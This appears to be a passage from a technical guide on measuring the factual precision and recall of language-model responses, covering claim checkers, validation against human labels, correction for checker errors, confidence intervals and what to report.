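A longer response usually covers more of the reference facts, but the model may have to include facts it reproduces less reliably. In a study of response length, Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of about 100 to 500 words. Precision fell from 94.5% at the shortest length to 90.5% at the longest. In responses about other subjects, such as viruses, it fell only from 98.1% to 96.9%.

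These small drops in precision can mean a large increase in the number of unsupported claims. If the number of claims grows in proportion to length, a 500-word biography contains almost five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one, and almost nine times as many unsupported ones.

Early mistakes do not seem to cause later ones. Zhao and colleagues put an error into the first sentence of each biography and had GPT-4o continue. Precision in the rest of the text was 91.2%, compared with 90.8% after the original sentence. The length of the preceding text made no clear difference either. Precision fell more when the model kept writing about one subject than when it moved between subjects, which suggests it was running out of facts it could state reliably.

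A model can raise its expected F1 by continuing past that point. In the ten-claim example, the same six facts count towards precision and recall, so F1 is twice six divided by the sum of the ten claims and the fifteen reference facts, or 12/25. One more claim adds 1 to the denominator and, if it is supported and on the list, 2 to the numerator. It therefore raises the expected F1 if its chance of being both supported and on the list is more than half the current F1, which here is 24%.

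Suppose the model adds ten such guesses and three succeed. Recall rises from 0.40 to 0.60 and precision falls from 0.60 to 0.45. F1 rises from 0.48 to 0.51, although seven of the ten additions earned no credit and may be false. F1@K also rewards this guessing until the response reaches K supported claims. An evaluator who considers errors worse than omissions can use F0.5, which gives precision more weight and falls from 0.55 to 0.47 in this example.

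The trade-off applies mainly when a single model writes more or less. A better model can have both higher precision and higher recall. In Liu and colleagues' results, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model had 74.9% precision and 36.0% recall, while its 123-billion-parameter model had 82.2% and 46.6%. Writing more also doesn't guarantee much higher recall. Based on Jafari and colleagues' ratios for LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 60 claims per response and GPT-4o-mini about 38. Gemini's recall was less than two points higher, and its precision was ten points lower.

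## Checking the score against human judgement and correcting it

Extraction, search and labelling can each introduce errors that the final percentage doesn't show. To find out how far to trust the automatic score, the evaluator needs to compare it with the result people get when they label part of the same output.

### Labelling a sample by hand

1. Draw responses at random from every model in the comparison.
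2. Write down the criterion, including how to treat neutral claims and how much rounding or background knowledge to allow. The annotators and the checker need the same rules, because switching from faithfulness to correctness can change hundreds of labels, as Valjakka and colleagues found.
3. Have two people label the claims independently, without seeing the checker's labels.
4. Measure how often they agree, then settle the disagreements.
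5. Compute the score from the human labels and compare it with the automatic score.

Comparing the score with human judgement can reveal only the errors that annotators can see. If they read only the retrieved passages, they test only the checker. They can also catch evidence that the search missed if they have access to the whole reference corpus, and errors in how the response was split into claims if they have the original response.

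A random sample may contain few of the cases that checkers get wrong most often. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five checkers on the LLM-AggreFact collection. The checkers tended to accept unsupported claims that copied the document's wording and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it. Godbole and Jia advise sampling claims at several levels of word overlap. This helps evaluators find a checker's errors, but they still need a random sample to estimate how often those errors occur.

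Raw agreement between annotators can overstate their reliability when most claims are supported. If two people each label 90% of claims as supported, they will agree on 82% by chance. Actual agreement of 95% then gives a Cohen's kappa of only 0.72. With an even split between supported and unsupported claims, the same 95% would give 0.90.

Agreement also depends on what people have to judge. In *MedRAGChecker*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) had two annotators rate answers to 100 medical questions from 1 to 5. Kappa was 0.67 for whether the extracted claims represented the answer, but 0.32 for the answer's correctness and 0.27 for its completeness. Low agreement on these last two ratings limits how closely any automatic score can match both annotators. The correctness ratings differed by at least two points on 34 answers. In 18 of these, the annotators disagreed about whether a partial answer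 to a multi-part question counts as correct, which a clearer written rule might have settled.

Recall needs to be checked separately. In *FIRE-Bench*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) score the conclusions of AI research agents by matching the claims in them with published findings. They validated a third of the reference cases by hand and found that the automatic method had a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.86. If those figures describe its matches, the method reports about 91 matches for every 100 real ones, so it slightly understates how much the agents rediscovered.

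### Ranking and level

An automatic score can rank systems correctly and still be far from the human score. In this invented example, two methods score the same three systems.

| System | Human score | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 70% | 81% |
| Y | 80% | 60% | 82% |
| Z | 70% | 50% | 71% |

Method A ranks the systems perfectly, but every score is 20 points too low. Its *Pearson correlation* with the human scores, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, is 1.00, and so is its *Spearman correlation*, which uses only the order. The constant gap does not affect either correlation, but it gives a *mean absolute error*, the average size of the gap, of 20 points.

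Method B has a mean absolute error of only 4 points, but it ranks the two best systems in the wrong order, and its Spearman correlation is 0.50. Method A is better for picking a system, but it would be misleading for deciding whether a system meets a target of 85%, or for comparing a score with one that another team obtained differently. The average signed difference (−20 points for Method A and −2 for Method B) is also worth reporting, because absolute error doesn't show whether the scores are too high or too low.

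### RefChecker and three earlier methods

Hu and colleagues compared the hallucination rates from RefChecker and three earlier methods with rates from human labels. FActScore and FacTool both split a response into short claims and assign one of two labels to each claim. SelfCheckGPT needs no reference text, because it checks each sentence against other responses from the same model. Each cell in the table gives the Pearson correlation with the human rates, then the Spearman correlation.

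| Method | Zero context | Noisy context | Accurate context |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.35 / 0.43 | 0.36 / 0.32 | 0.40 / 0.33 |
| FActScore | 0.43 / 0.46 | 0.33 / 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.27 |
| FacTool | 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.31 / 0.33 |
| RefChecker, GPT-4 for both steps | 0.84 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.59 / 0.56 |
| RefChecker, Mistral and AlignScore | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.43 |

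The published paper reports that RefChecker beat "the best alternative" by 18.2 to 27.2 points, with correlations multiplied by 100. These figures compare the Pearson correlations of RefChecker's GPT-4 version and FacTool. But SelfCheckGPT had a higher Pearson correlation than FacTool in the accurate-context setting, so RefChecker's lead over the strongest rival in each setting was 18.2 to 24.2 points.

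Hu and colleagues gave a different range, 6.8 to 26.1 points, in their first preprint. The earlier methods' results are the same in both versions. The preprint's best pairing of commercial models used Claude 2 as the extractor, and replacing it with GPT-4 raised the Pearson correlation in noisy context from 0.53 to 0.65. (The top of the preprint's range is also a gap in Spearman correlation, so the two ranges don't measure quite the same thing.)

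RefChecker had some advantages in this comparison. Hu and colleagues report the pairings that did best on these human labels, and the annotators labelled triples. RefChecker's lead is probably too large for these advantages to explain fully.

The choice of dataset matters at least as much. On SelfCheckGPT's own test set of 238 GPT-3 biographies, SelfCheckGPT's scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with human judgement, and those of the best version of RefChecker had 0.81. In the zero-context setting of RefChecker's data, SelfCheckGPT's correlation was less than half as high. Correlation depends partly on how much the responses differ in quality, so a correlation measured on one dataset is a poor guide to the correlation on another.

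### Triples, sentences and qualifiers

*TriQua* compares three claim formats with human scores for the 157 ChatGPT biographies from Min and colleagues. Five language models each ran the full procedure, and the ranges below cover all five.

| Measure | Plain triples | Sentences | Triples with qualifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.86–0.90 | 0.88–0.89 | 0.89–0.91 |
| Spearman correlation | 0.85–0.89 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.87–0.89 |
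| Mean absolute error, in points | 8.5–10.1 | 8.7–9.0 | 7.9–8.5 |

Fourteen of the 15 combinations had a Pearson correlation between 0.88 and 0.91, so the format hardly affects how well the method ranks the biographies. Triples with qualifiers had the lowest absolute error with every model, but they always beat sentences by less than one point.

In a further test, the level of the scores changed while their ranking stayed almost the same. When *TriQua* counted each triple and its qualifiers as one claim instead of several units, the Pearson correlation fell by only 0.01–0.02, but the mean absolute error rose by 1.0 to 1.8 points. This rise was larger than the difference in error between sentences and triples with qualifiers.

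An error of eight points on a typical biography may matter less for the average of all 157 if some scores are too high and others too low, but the published figures don't show whether that happens. Biographies suit plain triples, so the formats might differ more on other subjects.

### What a correlation can hide

A score can correlate with human ratings for the wrong reason. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) tested metrics from four software libraries on a system that uses a telecommunications company's documents to answer questions. Two evaluators rated the system's answers to 96 questions, and their ratings correlated at 0.85. RAGChecker's measures of the answers correlated very strongly with the average rating, and recall had the strongest correlation among them.

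RAGChecker's measure of the search also correlated at almost 0.7 with the ratings, although it checks only whether the retrieved passages contain the gold answer's facts. Brabant doubts that search quality alone explains this, and suggests that the measure partly reflects how easy the questions are. A score based purely on difficulty would correlate with the ratings, because easy questions get better answers, but it would be useless for comparing systems, because every system would get the same score.

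Brabant recommends testing at least two systems. The evaluator can then check, for each question, whether the metric gives a higher score to the answer that people prefer. More questions would also help, because with 96 answers, a correlation of 0.7 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.58 to 0.79.

A weak correlation is equally hard to interpret. In Ji and colleagues' medical study, the share of claims that the retrieved passages supported had a Spearman correlation of 0.47 with people's ratings of correctness. The share of contradicted claims had a correlation of 0.23, presumably reported without its minus sign, since more contradictions should mean lower ratings. Disagreement among the annotators limits how high these correlations could be. The ratings also measure something different from the scores, since an answer can follow its passages closely and still be bad medical advice.

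Good agreement on one kind of text may not carry over to another. Ji and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o label the same claims with the same evidence. The two models agreed on 96.2% of labels for questions based on research abstracts, but on only 32.1% for questions from a Reddit health forum. One model's answers to the forum questions had a precision of 31.4% with GPT-4.1 as the checker and 12.7% with GPT-4o.

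### Equal accuracy, different scores

Godbole and Jia also show how much a checker can distort the measured error rate. On one set of dialogue summaries, all five checkers had a balanced accuracy of 68–72%, but three underestimated every system's error rate and two overestimated it. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates were up to 12.9 points too low for the share of unsupported claims, and up to 29.8 points too low for the share of summaries with at least one. The second error is larger because missing a single unsupported claim can cause a whole summary to be counted as error-free.

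They then compared pairs of systems on eight datasets. On average, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%. In these mistakes, the checker either found a significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that they did show. No checker reversed a significant difference. The checkers date from 2024, and newer ones are more accurate, but Hobbs and Hinson's results show that checkers with similar accuracy can still make very different errors.

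### Correcting for checker errors

An evaluator who knows how often the checker makes each kind of mistake can estimate the true precision. Suppose a checker correctly labels 90% of supported claims and 80% of unsupported ones, and 80 out of 100 claims are supported. The checker accepts 72 of those 80 and wrongly accepts four of the other 20, so measured precision is 76%, while true precision is 80%.

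The correction works backwards from the 76%. Let *m* be the measured precision, *t* the true precision, *s* the share of supported claims that the checker recognises and *u* the share of unsupported claims that it recognises. Then:

m = t × s + (1 − t) × (1 − u)

t = (m + u − 1) / (s + u − 1) = (0.76 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) = 0.56 / 0.70 = 0.80

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction, after a 1978 paper on medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers and shows that the direction of the error depends on the true score. The measured score is right only when true precision equals (1 − u) / (2 − s − u), which is 67% for this checker. It is too low above that point and too high below it, so a checker makes good and bad systems look more alike than they are.

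The correction covers only the errors that the annotators could see. If they read only the retrieved passages, the corrected score still includes errors from the search. The correction also applies to the total, so it doesn't identify which claims are mislabelled.

### When the correction fails

The formula works only if *s* + *u* is above 1. At exactly 1, the checker is no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero. The closer the sum is to 1, the more the correction magnifies errors in measured precision. With the checker in the example, a one-point error becomes 1.4 points after correction. If *s* + *u* were 1.2, it would become five points. A corrected score below 0% or above 100% is a sign that the estimated error rates don't fit the data.

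The checker's estimated error rates can also be wrong because the labelled sample contains too few unsupported claims. Godbole and Jia estimated a checker's error rates from one system's output and used them to correct the scores of five others, repeating this for each system. The table gives the average absolute error, in points. The last column gives the error for a different remedy, which adjusts the probability threshold for accepting a claim until the checker's total matches the human labels.

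| Dataset | Uncorrected | Corrected | Adjusted cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (CNN/Daily Mail) | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 |
| Answers from web passages (MARCO) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 |
| Recent news | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 |
| Business descriptions (Yelp) | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 |

The correction made the estimate worse on three of the four datasets. The estimate worsened most when the rates came from the system with the fewest errors, which raised the average error on the CNN/Daily Mail summaries from 4.5 to 65.6 points. Godbole and Jia advise against taking the rates from the best system. Adjusting the cut-off worked better in every case, but it requires a checker that returns a probability.

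Comparing two models adds another risk, because the checker may be less accurate on one than on the other. Suppose model A's true precision is 80% and the checker has the error rates above. Model B's true precision is 82%, but B paraphrases more, so the checker marks only 82% of its supported claims as supported. B's measured precision is then about 71%. Correcting it with A's error rates gives about 73%, so B appears seven points worse than A when it is actually two points better.

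This can happen with real models. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had language models grade answers to exam questions from MMLU-Pro. On biology, one grader's value of *s* + *u* − 1 was 0.18 for Gemma 3 12B's answers and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5 7B's. Using the same error rates for both models reversed the sign of their difference, and the confidence interval did not reveal this. Fiedler recommends reporting *s* + *u* − 1 for each model, along with the difference in this value between models and its confidence interval. If that interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction.

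An alternative called *prediction-powered inference* starts from the human labels for one model:

estimate = human score on the sample + λ × (checker's score on all the output − checker's score on the sample)

The weight λ is chosen to make the estimate as precise as possible. For example, people might find 78% of the sampled claims supported, while the checker gives 74% for the sample and 76% for all the output. If λ is 0.6, the estimate is then about 79%. In Fiedler's simulations this method worked much better with weak graders, but it generally needs separate human labels for every model.

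### Confidence intervals

Claims from the same response tend to be right or wrong together, because a model that knows little about a person will probably make several mistakes in that person's biography. Three thousand claims from 100 biographies therefore contain less information than 3,000 claims from separate ones. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, gives the standard measure of this loss, the *design effect*:

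design effect = 1 + ρ × (average claims per response − 1)

If precision is 80% and the evaluator treats all 3,000 claims as independent, the 95% confidence interval is ±1.4 points. With 30 claims per response and a correlation ρ of 0.2 between claims in the same response, the design effect is 6.8. The interval grows by the square root of that, to ±3.7 points, and the 3,000 claims carry about as much information as 440 independent ones.

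The evaluator can avoid estimating ρ by resampling whole responses, which is how *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, handles grouped data:

1. Draw 100 responses at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keep all the claims in each.
2. Compute the score again.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

To compare two models, the evaluator draws the same prompts for both. If the final score is an average over responses, the evaluator can calculate its standard error directly from the individual response scores. This follows the advice in Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) to work from one average per question.

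Standard errors and confidence intervals can still be unreliable when samples are small. *GYROval* gives about 50 groups as the usual minimum for standard errors that allow for grouping. With 11 to 20 groups, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8–12%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against confidence intervals based on the normal distribution when there are fewer than a few hundred data points, and shows that they can fail for grouped questions even after the usual adjustment for grouping.

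A corrected score needs a wider interval, because the checker's error rates are estimates too. Lee and colleagues use this variance, to which they add small-sample adjustments:

variance = [m(1 − m)/n + (1 − t)² × u(1 − u)/nᵤ + t² × s(1 − s)/nₛ] / (s + u − 1)²

Here *n* is the number of claims that only the checker labelled, and *nₛ* and *nᵤ* are the numbers of supported and unsupported claims in the human-labelled sample. Suppose people label 200 independent claims, of which 160 are supported, and the checker alone labels so many more that the first term is negligible. The corrected score of 80% then has an interval of ±6.4 points. The 200 human labels alone would give ±5.5 points, and prediction-powered inference would give about ±4.2.

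In this example the Rogan–Gladen correction is worse than ignoring the checker. It can still save work when one labelled sample is reused for many models, provided the checker's error rates are the same for all of them.

### What to report

Another team needs the following details to reproduce a score.

| Part | What to state |
|---|---|
| Output | Model versions, prompts, settings, length limits, number of responses and refusals |
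| Reference corpus | Source, date of the saved copy, and subjects left out for lack of text |
| Criterion | Faithfulness or correctness, and how neutral claims count |
| Extractor | Model version, prompt, claim format, rule for duplicates, and number of sentences dropped |
| Search | Query, passage length, ranking method and number of passages |
| Checker | Model version, prompt, cut-off and rule for merging labels |
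| Calculation | Averaging or pooling, treatment of refusals, weights and length penalties |
| Recall | The reference fact set or target number, and the matching method |
| Human check | Sampling method, instructions, what the annotators could read, number of labels and agreement |
| Checker errors | Shares of supported and unsupported claims recognised, for each model |
| Result | Counts of all three labels, scores before and after correction, and how the interval allows for grouping |

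Version numbers matter because changing only the extractor moved one of RefChecker's correlations by 11 points. The most useful addition is a file listing every claim with its evidence and label, so that another team can recompute the score under different rules. When the texts are confidential, the evaluator can still release part of this. Brabant, for example, could not publish the company's questions but released the raw scores and analysis code.
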